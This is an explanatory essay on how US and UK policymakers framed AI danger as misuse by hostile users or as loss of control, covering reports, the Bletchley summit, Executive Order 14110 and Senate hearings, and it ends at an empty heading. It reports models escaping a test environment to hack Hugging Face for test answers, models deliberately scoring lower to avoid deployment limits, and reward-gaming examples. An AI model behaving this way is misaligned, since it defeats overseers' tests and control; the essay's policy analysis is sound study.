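# Who Uses AI or AI Itself: How Policymakers Framed the Danger and What They Funded

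## What is the difference between fearing who uses AI and fearing AI itself?

Governments that treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger can fear two different things. One is that the wrong people will use it, such as a rival state, a terrorist group or a criminal. The other is that nobody will be able to control it, including the company that built it. An official can worry about both, and some safety measures help with both. Other measures help with only one, so a government's idea of the danger may affect which laws it writes and which research it funds. In the United States and the United Kingdom, fear of hostile users appears to have gained ground in recent years. Whether it displaced fear of uncontrolled systems depends on how the two fears are defined and what counts as displacement.

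### One skill, two descriptions

The ability to find security flaws in software shows how the two fears differ. In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), presents this skill almost as a weapon. It describes such models as "dangerous in the wrong hands", warns that they could strengthen adversaries of the United States and its allies, and gives their arrival as a reason for those countries to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic therefore limited who could use the model. It gave access to eleven partner organizations and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, but not to the general public. By October it was vetting security professionals for three tiers of access.

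In July 2026, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its own models had used the same skill to break out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. No hostile user took part. OpenAI's staff were measuring how well the models could hack, and had loosened their usual refusals to see their full ability. The kind of test that developers run because they worry about hackers had produced an example of a system doing what its developer did not want.

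Experts disagreed on how to describe even this. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who rejected the word "rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word was fair for behavior so far outside what OpenAI intended, though he did not mean that the models had developed malicious goals.

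If the danger is a weapon in a rival's hands, the obvious response is to keep the rival from getting it, through export controls on AI chips, screening of users, and security to prevent theft of the model. Screening users would not have helped in July, because the only users were OpenAI's own testers. If the danger is instead a system that acts against its developer's wishes, the natural responses are alignment research (work on making a system's aims match what people intend), a dependable way to shut the system down, and limits on training systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

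The paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the technical work along similar lines. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The plan against hostile users is to identify dangerous capabilities early and then guard them with security, access restrictions and monitoring. The plan against systems with the wrong aims starts with better oversight and training, then adds monitoring and access control in case those fail. Because both plans use monitoring and access control, a budget line for "AI security" may pay for protection against either danger.

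A larger group, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, drew up research priorities in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists priorities for cyber misuse and loss of control separately. The cyber list includes harder tests of hacking ability, faster repair of flaws, and trials in which testers deliberately retrain openly released models to do harm. The loss-of-control list includes tests that work even when a model can recognize them, red lines for abilities that would undermine human control, and checks on the AI systems developers now use to supervise other AI systems. Agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers and shared incident reporting appear in every area.

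Capability tests and incident reports are thus the clearest common ground between the two concerns, though a test serves both only if someone designs it to. A tester worried about hackers wants to know the most that a model can do, while one worried about the model itself also has to check whether the score reflects its real ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment.

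Measures against one danger can also worsen the other. A system that reliably follows instructions will follow a terrorist's instructions too, unless something else stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment need not do so in principle. They recommend adding other protections, above all good governance. Government money spent against one danger therefore does not necessarily reduce the other.

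### The terms

Framing means selecting some features of a problem so that a particular cause and remedy seem natural. A framing need not be false. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both accurately described what their models could do, but they emphasized different things.

"Wielder-centric" descriptions of AI danger focus on who holds and uses the technology, while "system-centric" descriptions focus on whether anyone can understand, direct and stop the AI system. Neither term is established, and they describe statements better than they describe people, since the same official may speak in both ways within an hour. A common form of wielder-centric framing is race framing, in which the main danger is that a rival country, usually China, leads in AI.

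An older division, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), has three categories: misuse, accidents and structural risk. At the time, analysts mostly used only the first two. In its clearest form, misuse is when a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. Structural risk comes from the situation AI creates, such as a race, rather than from any one bad user or faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, which helped start and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

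The categories differ in what change would have prevented the harm. People who think in terms of misuse look to a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents look to an engineer's competence and caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about structure is that in many situations, changing any one person would leave the risk about the same.

The same event can belong to more than one category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, and a policymaker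 who saw only the accident would have funded better cameras without addressing that cause.

Misalignment, a narrower category than accident, means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal from training that seemed to go well.

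Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same report lists three conditions for it: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the tendency, but the report also includes cases where a person deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control, which are both misuse and loss of control. The report, published in February 2026, before the July incident, concluded from evidence predating December 2025 that current systems could not yet cause loss of control.

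Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control from research groups, expert statements and legislation and found no consensus. The broadest they quote, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, can cover a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The July incident would probably count under that wording, but it would not count under the stricter definition, because security staff stopped the intrusion. Stix and colleagues propose three grades. "Deviation", which seems to fit the July incident, covers events that do limited harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction.

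In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing on the subject for never defining control. They hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. On that view, OpenAI lost control of a test, while the wider public lost little or no control. The distinction is useful when reading political speech, where "losing control of AI" may refer to a company's test, a nation's lead or the future of humanity. The better default is to reserve the term for cases where there is no clear way to regain control, and to describe milder cases specifically.

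### Sorting a statement

Most statements are either wielder-centric or system-centric. A statement is wielder-centric if the speaker blames a user for the harm and the harm would vanish if only trustworthy people held the system. It is system-centric if the speaker blames the system's own conduct and the harm would remain, because even well-meaning holders could not reliably direct or stop the system. "Trustworthy" has to mean well-intentioned and ordinarily careful. If it meant perfectly competent, holders would never lose control of the system, and the second criterion would classify every statement as wielder-centric.

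Anthropic's April announcement is clearly wielder-centric, because the harm comes from attackers and the same skill is beneficial when defenders use it.

OpenAI's July statement combines both framings. The harm came from the models' own behavior, despite the good intentions of the developer's staff who ran them. That is a system-centric concern, and the promises of better alignment, containment and monitoring are system-centric too. The statement is also wielder-centric, because OpenAI argued that security teams need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and offered defenders trusted access. Statements like this should be classified as mixed, since putting them in a single category would lose information.

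Statements about a race with China need more careful classification, because they can express either fear. If a senator warns that China must not reach AGI first, the fear is wielder-centric, because the harm would vanish if only trusted countries had the technology. Another senator might warn that racing China will push American companies to release systems they cannot control. That harm is system-centric, though its cause is structural. A keyword count would put both warnings in the same category.

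Ordinary unreliability is the other case that is hard to classify. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does harm even when nobody misuses it, so it passes the second question. But complaints about it are usually about product quality. They belong under system-centric framing only if the speaker worries that nobody can understand, direct or stop the system. Otherwise, complaints about faulty software would inflate the apparent concern about uncontrolled AI.

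### What "displaced" would have to mean

The wielder-centric framing displaced the system-centric framing only if the system-centric framing once held a leading place and then lost it to the wielder-centric one. More talk about hostile states is not enough to show this, since concern about both dangers can grow together. Three measures can help test the claim.

Attention in debate is how often and how prominently speakers in hearings and news stories raise each danger. It is the easiest to observe and probably the least binding, because talking takes little effort and follows events. Both the count and the share matter, since a topic can come up more often than before and still make up a smaller share of the debate.

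The wording of official mandates means the text in laws, orders and founding documents that sets out an agency's job. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. That duty would stand even if legislators stopped talking about the danger. Agencies can also change their work without a new mandate, or get a new name and keep doing the same work.

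Money here means public funding, which is the hardest of the three to interpret. Testing an AI's hacking skill addresses both fears, so funding for it is weak evidence of which fear prevailed. Spending on measures that address mainly one fear, such as chip export enforcement or alignment research, is better evidence. But low spending on alignment shows displacement only if governments once spent more or had planned to.

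At least four hypotheses could explain a rise in wielder-centric framing:

- Displacement. Concern about uncontrolled systems led, then lost its place to concern about hostile users. Its share of debate should fall from a high starting point, and mandates and money should follow, perhaps after a delay.
- Merger. The two concerns joined, and officials came to treat uncontrolled AI as one more threat to national security. Mixed statements should then become more common. Stix and colleagues already write this way: they grade loss of control partly by the thresholds that the US government uses for national-level emergencies.
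- A system-centric framing that never led. A few striking warnings made it seem dominant, while most officials were always more worried about other things. In that case its share should be low from the start, and there was nothing to displace.
- A temporary change. Concern about uncontrolled systems fell and then came back. The July incident makes this one testable, since a lasting displacement should survive a vivid example of the danger that governments had supposedly set aside.

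The answer may differ by country and by measure. Merger is compatible with any of the other possibilities. It is also the easiest to mistake for displacement, because a document that discusses loss of control under the heading of security can seem, from its title, to no longer cover it.

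## Was loss of control ever a leading concern of governments before 2024?

Loss of control became one of governments' leading concerns in 2023, though they nearly always raised it alongside misuse. Before that year, the US government treated uncontrollable AI as a remote possibility. Then, within about eight months, an international summit, the founding plan of a British institute and an American executive order all covered loss of control. Officials listed misuse beside it in all three, usually first, so it was a less dominant concern than the alarm of 2023 might suggest.

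### The reports of 2016 to 2021

In October 2016 the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials from across the federal agencies wrote it. The report, about 40 pages long, had four paragraphs on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). It described the fear of superintelligence fairly, including the possibility of human extinction, but associated it with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders". It concluded that this fear "should have little impact on current policy".

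They had two reasons. First, they agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that artificial general intelligence was at least decades away. Second, they thought the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost exactly the same whether or not the fear was justified. By dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and funding research on longer-term capabilities, the government would build the capacity it might need later. This second argument doesn't depend on a forecast, and it is plausible for basic research and testing. It is much weaker for measures such as limits on training powerful systems, because present problems like biased sentencing tools give governments no reason to adopt them.

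The same officials spent about two more pages on the safety and control of ordinary AI. They borrowed their examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate how AI can go wrong. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. The officials took a modest system-centric position, that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. Cybersecurity and weapons got about three pages, and the weapons pages dealt mostly with the laws of war. In one of their 23 recommendations, the officials asked professional societies to act on AI safety engineering. They asked the government to act on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Neither loss of control nor misuse was the leading concern, and much of the rest of the report covered jobs, fairness, research,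 and the regulation of cars and drones.

President Obama seemed more concerned about hostile users of AI than about AI itself. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, describes an interview Obama gave to Wired the month it was published. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told the national security team to worry more about near-term security, which in the interview meant hostile groups breaking into computer systems.

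In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave that worry its fullest treatment yet. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and think tanks. They did not speak for any government, but they addressed their first recommendation to policymakers. They considered only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine another's security. They left accidents to the separate field of AI safety, and they also left out races in which competitors neglect safety, though they called that danger "real, important, and urgent". The report runs to about 100 pages and discusses accidents with highly capable systems in one paragraph of the conclusion. Even there, the authors soon return to misuse and warn that such systems might do the bidding of whoever gave them goals.

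The report deliberately focuses on people who use AI to do harm, because its writers thought others had neglected malicious use. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, was also the lead author of the cleaning-robot paper and later became Anthropic's chief executive. Specialists therefore seem to have divided the two concerns among themselves more than they competed over them.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on national security and defense. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Half of the 16 chapters of NSCAI's *The Final Report* come under the heading of winning the technology competition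 and cover subjects such as talent, microchips and intellectual property.

NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* names five threats: propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, cyberattacks, "adversarial AI" and biotechnology. An adversary or competitor is behind each one. "Adversarial AI" refers to people who deceive, poison or steal AI systems, not to hostile machines.

Two chapters came closer to the system-centric concern, one on autonomous weapons and one on "justified confidence" in AI. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) devotes about nine pages to autonomous weapons and about four to justified confidence, compared with at least 47 to the technology competition. The commissioners wanted dependable systems partly because soldiers and analysts would refuse to use anything else, and they warned that slow adoption was also dangerous. They therefore treated reliability mainly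 as a condition for competing. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* covers general AI in one of five short entries on the frontiers of research. Overall, the commission's work is a clear case of race framing.

The British government had gone slightly further in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, writing that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. But the passage was brief, and the strategy was mostly about investment, skills and growth.

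### How loss of control entered official language

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier, for at least six months. The signers wrote that laboratories were racing to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but no government did. The letter also raised propaganda and job losses, but it was mainly about the danger from AI systems themselves, and it treated the race between companies as a structural cause.

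The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released in May is harder to classify. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes it in full. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it, as could someone who feared an AI system that nobody could stop. That breadth probably helped attract signatures, but it makes the statement weak evidence of concern about loss of control in particular.

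In the summer of 2023, the British House of Commons committee on science and technology listed "the existential challenge" among 12 challenges that policymakers should address, as Hadshar notes. The committee put it last, attributed the concern to "some people", and concluded that if they were right, governance would have to protect national security. This is an early example of the merger hypothesis, since the committee treated uncontrolled AI as one more security threat.

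Loss of control received its most prominent official recognition in November 2023, when the UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's scope for the summit, as quoted by Hadshar, covered both misuse, "where a bad actor is aided by new AI capabilities" in, for example, a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The government gave the two risks equal standing, which neither the White House nor the NSCAI had done before 2023.

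The discussions were broader than the scope. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from a Washington think tank, describes four groups of risks:

- misuse, mainly by people and groups other than states
- unexpected capabilities in the most advanced systems
- "rogue AI", including loss of control
- the spread of AI through society, with effects such as bias, lost jobs and disinformation

Only the third is plainly about AI itself. The second could be about AI itself or its users, since an unforeseen ability might help a system escape supervision or help a criminal.

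The list omits rival states, at least partly for diplomatic reasons. The UK had invited China, and an argument between rivals would have defeated the purpose. CSIS observed that the cybersecurity discussion therefore seemed confined to non-state attackers, whereas many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington regarded China as a major concern. The Bletchley agenda is thus a poor guide to how much governments worried about rivals in 2023, and comparing it with a later, franker document about China would exaggerate how much that worry changed.

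The joint declaration, which the United States and China both signed, kept both misuse and loss of control as concerns. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its central sentence, which lists "potential intentional misuse" first and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" second. According to CSIS, however, the delegates regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and not as an existential risk. They did resolve to define which decisions people should never hand to an AI system.

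The strongest objection to the summit's focus on loss of control came from people who wanted attention to present harms, rather than from those more concerned with hostile users. Speaking at the US embassy on the first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups in London for the summit had no invitation and met at the British Library instead. CSIS reports that many critics saw the narrow agenda as a takeover of AI safety by powerful companies. In 2023, the main alternative to the loss-of-control framing was therefore often concern about bias and discrimination, which does not fit neatly under either loss of control or hostile users. If loss of control later took up a smaller share of the debate, some of that share could have gone to bias and discrimination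 rather than to hostile users.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit. The government described its mission as avoiding surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and assigned it to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and share information. The testing plan prioritized dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. As an official mandate, the plan is firmer evidence of the government's concerns than a speech or a communiqué, but loss of control was only one of its four priorities.

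### What Executive Order 14110 covered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the summit. Much of it dealt with issues such as consumer protection, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is relevant here because developers of such models had to report to the government.

The definition begins with technical features. The model must have learned from broad data, generally without human labels, and must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It must be useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. Three examples of such threats follow:

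- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is wielder-centric, and the wielder is an amateur. A state with its own weapons scientists is outside the wording.
- The model enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. No attacker is specified, but "enabling" an operation suggests that somebody wants to carry it out. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which the models did the hacking unasked, shows that the same ability can matter without such a person.
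- The model permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This is the system-centric clause, though the drafters did not specify who evades. The natural reading is that the model does. A person using a model to hide something from regulators might also fit.

The word "or" joins the three dangers, so a model had to pose only one of them to meet the definition, and the words "such as" left room for others. The third clause covers only part of loss of control, since a system could escape supervision through speed or complexity without deceiving anyone. A closing sentence added that a model still met the definition if its developer had installed safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. That sentence is about misuse, because a safeguard against users does little about a system that deceives its own developer.

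The duties also covered both misuse and loss of control. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or copy or spread itself. The interim threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but it was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data. CSIS singled out biosecurity as one of the few subjects on which the order was specific. Loss of control appeared in one clause of the definition and one item in the testing duties, but it had no separate threshold.

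President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but had not finished it. The revocation removed the order's weapons and cyber clauses along with the clearest federal text on AI that evades human control, so it does not show that one concern displaced the other. Trump's party had campaigned against the order as a burden on innovation and a vehicle for left-wing ideas, and neither complaint was about which danger mattered more. Loss of control also stayed in official texts elsewhere. By late 2025, as Stix and colleagues point out, it was in the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act and in the Californian law.

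### What drove the change in 2023

Part of the explanation is who was giving the warning. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio told a Senate hearing that July that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". Officials could no longer attribute the idea only to science fiction and a few industry leaders, as the White House had in 2016. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thought the fear was badly exaggerated.

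Their standing probably mattered more because there was little direct evidence. Hadshar reviewed the case that AI systems would develop the wrong goals and seek power to achieve them, and found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Many AI systems had satisfied the letter of a goal but missed its point. For example, an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing. But there was no public example of a system with the wrong goals seeking power. Several of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed, none of them skeptics, said experiments were only a small part of why they worried. A minister who took loss of control seriously in 2023 was mostly trusting an argument and the people who made it.

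ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users by the following November, and any legislator could try it. The 2016 case for setting superintelligence aside had rested on the expectation that general AI was decades away, and ChatGPT made that expectation much harder to rely on. Experts still disagreed. CSIS noted that some thought superintelligence possible in the 2020s, while others thought language models could never achieve it.

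The release of ChatGPT probably best explains the timing. Books and papers on uncontrollable AI had been available for years, and the White House had cited some of them in 2016, but official language changed only after the release. On its own, though, ChatGPT would have raised interest in every danger, from cheating in schools to propaganda. The scientists' warnings better explain why loss of control in particular got a share of that interest.

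Money was a more contested influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. Critics argued that the arrangement shifted policymakers' attention from present harms such as bias to speculative catastrophes, and that it favored licensing rules that would protect leading companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. In December Politico reported that the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, had helped shape Executive Order 14110.

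Horizon replied that it was nonpartisan, did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk, and did not direct their work once they joined an office. Its director was Remco Zwetsloot, co-author of the essay on structural risk. The reply is a better response to the charge that Horizon instructed its fellows than to the subtler charge that a funder can shape a debate just by deciding which kind of expert an overworked office gets for free.

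Still, the funding is a poor explanation for a swing toward loss of control specifically. Much of it began well before 2023, and it supported work on misuse too. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, also helped pay for the 2018 report on malicious use, and Brundage and colleagues included a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. RAND's grants covered biosecurity, the danger that the order addressed most precisely. If philanthropy did influence official language, it probably strengthened the fear of amateurs with biological weapons at least as much as the fear of losing control of AI.

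## What did members of Congress worry about in hearings from 2023 to June 2026?

Members of Congress worried mostly about jobs, elections, privacy, powerful companies and China. A few raised the risk of losing control of AI in 2023, and a few still did in 2025 and 2026. That risk seems never to have been the main topic of these hearings for long, so fear of hostile users can't have displaced it much. The bigger change was in which users members feared. In 2023 senators talked about scammers, election meddlers and Google. At a House hearing in June 2025 most members talked about the Chinese Communist Party, though their committee exists to monitor it.

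### A warning about survival, taken as one about jobs

The Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law held the first of six hearings on AI oversight on May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the panel, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. He asked what if the fake had endorsed Vladimir Putin or Ukraine's surrender. He listed known harms of AI, including disinformation, fraud, housing discrimination and the harassment of women. He said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

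Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal read the sentence aloud, told Altman that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman answered that he expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs away and create better ones, and he urged the senators to think of it as "a tool, not a creature".

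Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic who was testifying beside Altman, said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He didn't describe any of them, and Blumenthal handed over to Hawley.

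Senator Blumenthal had read the most quoted sentence about AI and human extinction, yet in May 2023 he supposed it was about unemployment. This was not only his fault. He offered his reading tentatively and followed it with an open question, and the person who wrote the warning declined twice to explain it.

The other early questions were also about familiar problems. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atomic bomb, but he mostly asked about manipulation. He cited research suggesting that a language model could predict people's survey answers from the media they consume, and asked what campaigns, companies or foreign governments might do with that ability before an election. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), he said AI would affect elections, jobs and security. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, did not want Congress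 to be as lenient with AI as it had been with social media. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and about an OpenAI music program that could imitate the country singer Garth Brooks.

Hawley's election question is wielder-centric, and most of the rest fits neither framing. Marcus came closest to a system-centric view when he called current models powerful, reckless and "difficult to control". But most of his examples were unreliable products, such as a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Altman proposed that the government license models above a capability threshold, which could have guarded against either danger.

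### What senators took from three experts

Blumenthal sounded different by July 25, at the panel's second hearing, which is transcribed in the "Principles for Regulation" volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control machine copying itself held their attention. He wanted a new agency that would both write rules and invest in countermeasures. His examples of what it should guard against were an AI that resists being turned off and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

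The choice of witnesses probably explains some of the difference. In May the panel heard from two company executives and Marcus. In July it heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Blumenthal said their written testimony had reinforced the nightmares.

Amodei sorted the risks by how soon he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, misuse would become serious in the medium term, and autonomous systems might threaten humanity later. He spent his opening remarks on misuse. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the scarcity of that knowledge helps prevent attacks. The models of 2023 could supply some of it,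 though unreliably, and Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years. He feared misuse by amateurs, which the weapons clause of the executive order that President Biden signed three months later also addressed.

Bengio warned that severe harm might come from malicious people or from an AI system whose strategies did not match human values. He suggested that governments watch who has access to a system, whether it is aligned, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Limits on capability and reach would help against both dangers. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, but some risk would remain, so he also wanted research on defenses against one.

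Russell had spent most of the previous decade working on how to control AI. He saw the core problem as systems pursuing objectives that their designers specified badly. For example, companies trained social media algorithms to maximize clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate users. Language models pose a harder problem because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn by imitating people and may absorb human goals. One of his remedies was a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system copied itself or broke into other computers. Three years later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

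Blumenthal discussed control of AI more than any of his colleagues, although his first question was about the 2024 election. In the second round, he imagined a superhuman system that decided on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. Later he asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" and the reporting of dangerous failures, and the witnesses supported both. He also followed up on Amodei's biological work by asking whether the law should set qualifications for the people who test models. The only idea he dismissed was a pause in AI development. He compared the industry to a gold rush and didn't think a pause would happen.

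Hawley wanted to know "who controls this technology", by which he meant which companies. He pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly at least 10 percent, and described a dystopia in which two or three corporations run AI like governments of their own. He also took up Amodei's recommendation on supply chain security, asking whether the United States should restrict Chinese components and what an invasion of Taiwan would do to AI chip production. Amodei said he was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places. Hawley then brought up workers in Kenya who were paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.

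*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary that Sen. Josh Hawley's office published the next day, lists his subjects as Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs. The summary is accurate, but it does not show how much of the hearing was about losing control of AI.

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake campaign videos and about scams that use a grandchild's cloned voice to beg for money. Blackburn returned to privacy and musicians. She complained that the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Of these four senators, only Blumenthal discussed loss of control at any length.

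Hawley's fear of Google is wielder-centric, but neither chip export controls nor alignment research would address it. The remedies it suggests are antitrust law and lawsuits, and Hawley and Blumenthal had just introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies. Any count of wielder-centric statements therefore has to record which wielder the speaker meant, which in 2023 often wasn't China. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, told Blumenthal that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, because Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies.

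### Three beliefs that senators and companies shared

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all six of the panel's hearings from 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages, most about three lines long, and looked for recurring ideas.

Leach found three beliefs in the hearings. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Russell put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and senators often repeated the industry's hopes without its qualifications. The second was that AI is inevitable. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests. Senator Chris Coons,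 for instance, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

These affect which remedies seem reasonable, although none of them is a fear. If AI is inevitable, a system-centric remedy such as a pause has little point. Export controls remain attractive, because a country can accept that AI is coming and still want its rivals to get it later. AI nationalism is close to race framing, and Leach found it in hearings that also discussed loss of control, so race framing did not arrive in Congress as a replacement for other concerns.

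Leach did not code passages as misuse or loss of control, so her study cannot show how much time each received. Some of its details also conflict and need checking. Her methods section and appendix give 21 witnesses, but elsewhere she writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives. She quotes the Nvidia executive as speaking at the first hearing, but her appendix lists him at the third.

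A more important problem is Leach's claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. In the transcripts, both supported licensing. Leach also cites Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of AI nationalism, then turns to a witness who wanted light regulation. But Klobuchar was asking for guardrails so that the United States would not leave the rules to other countries.

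### "The Matrix" at the China committee

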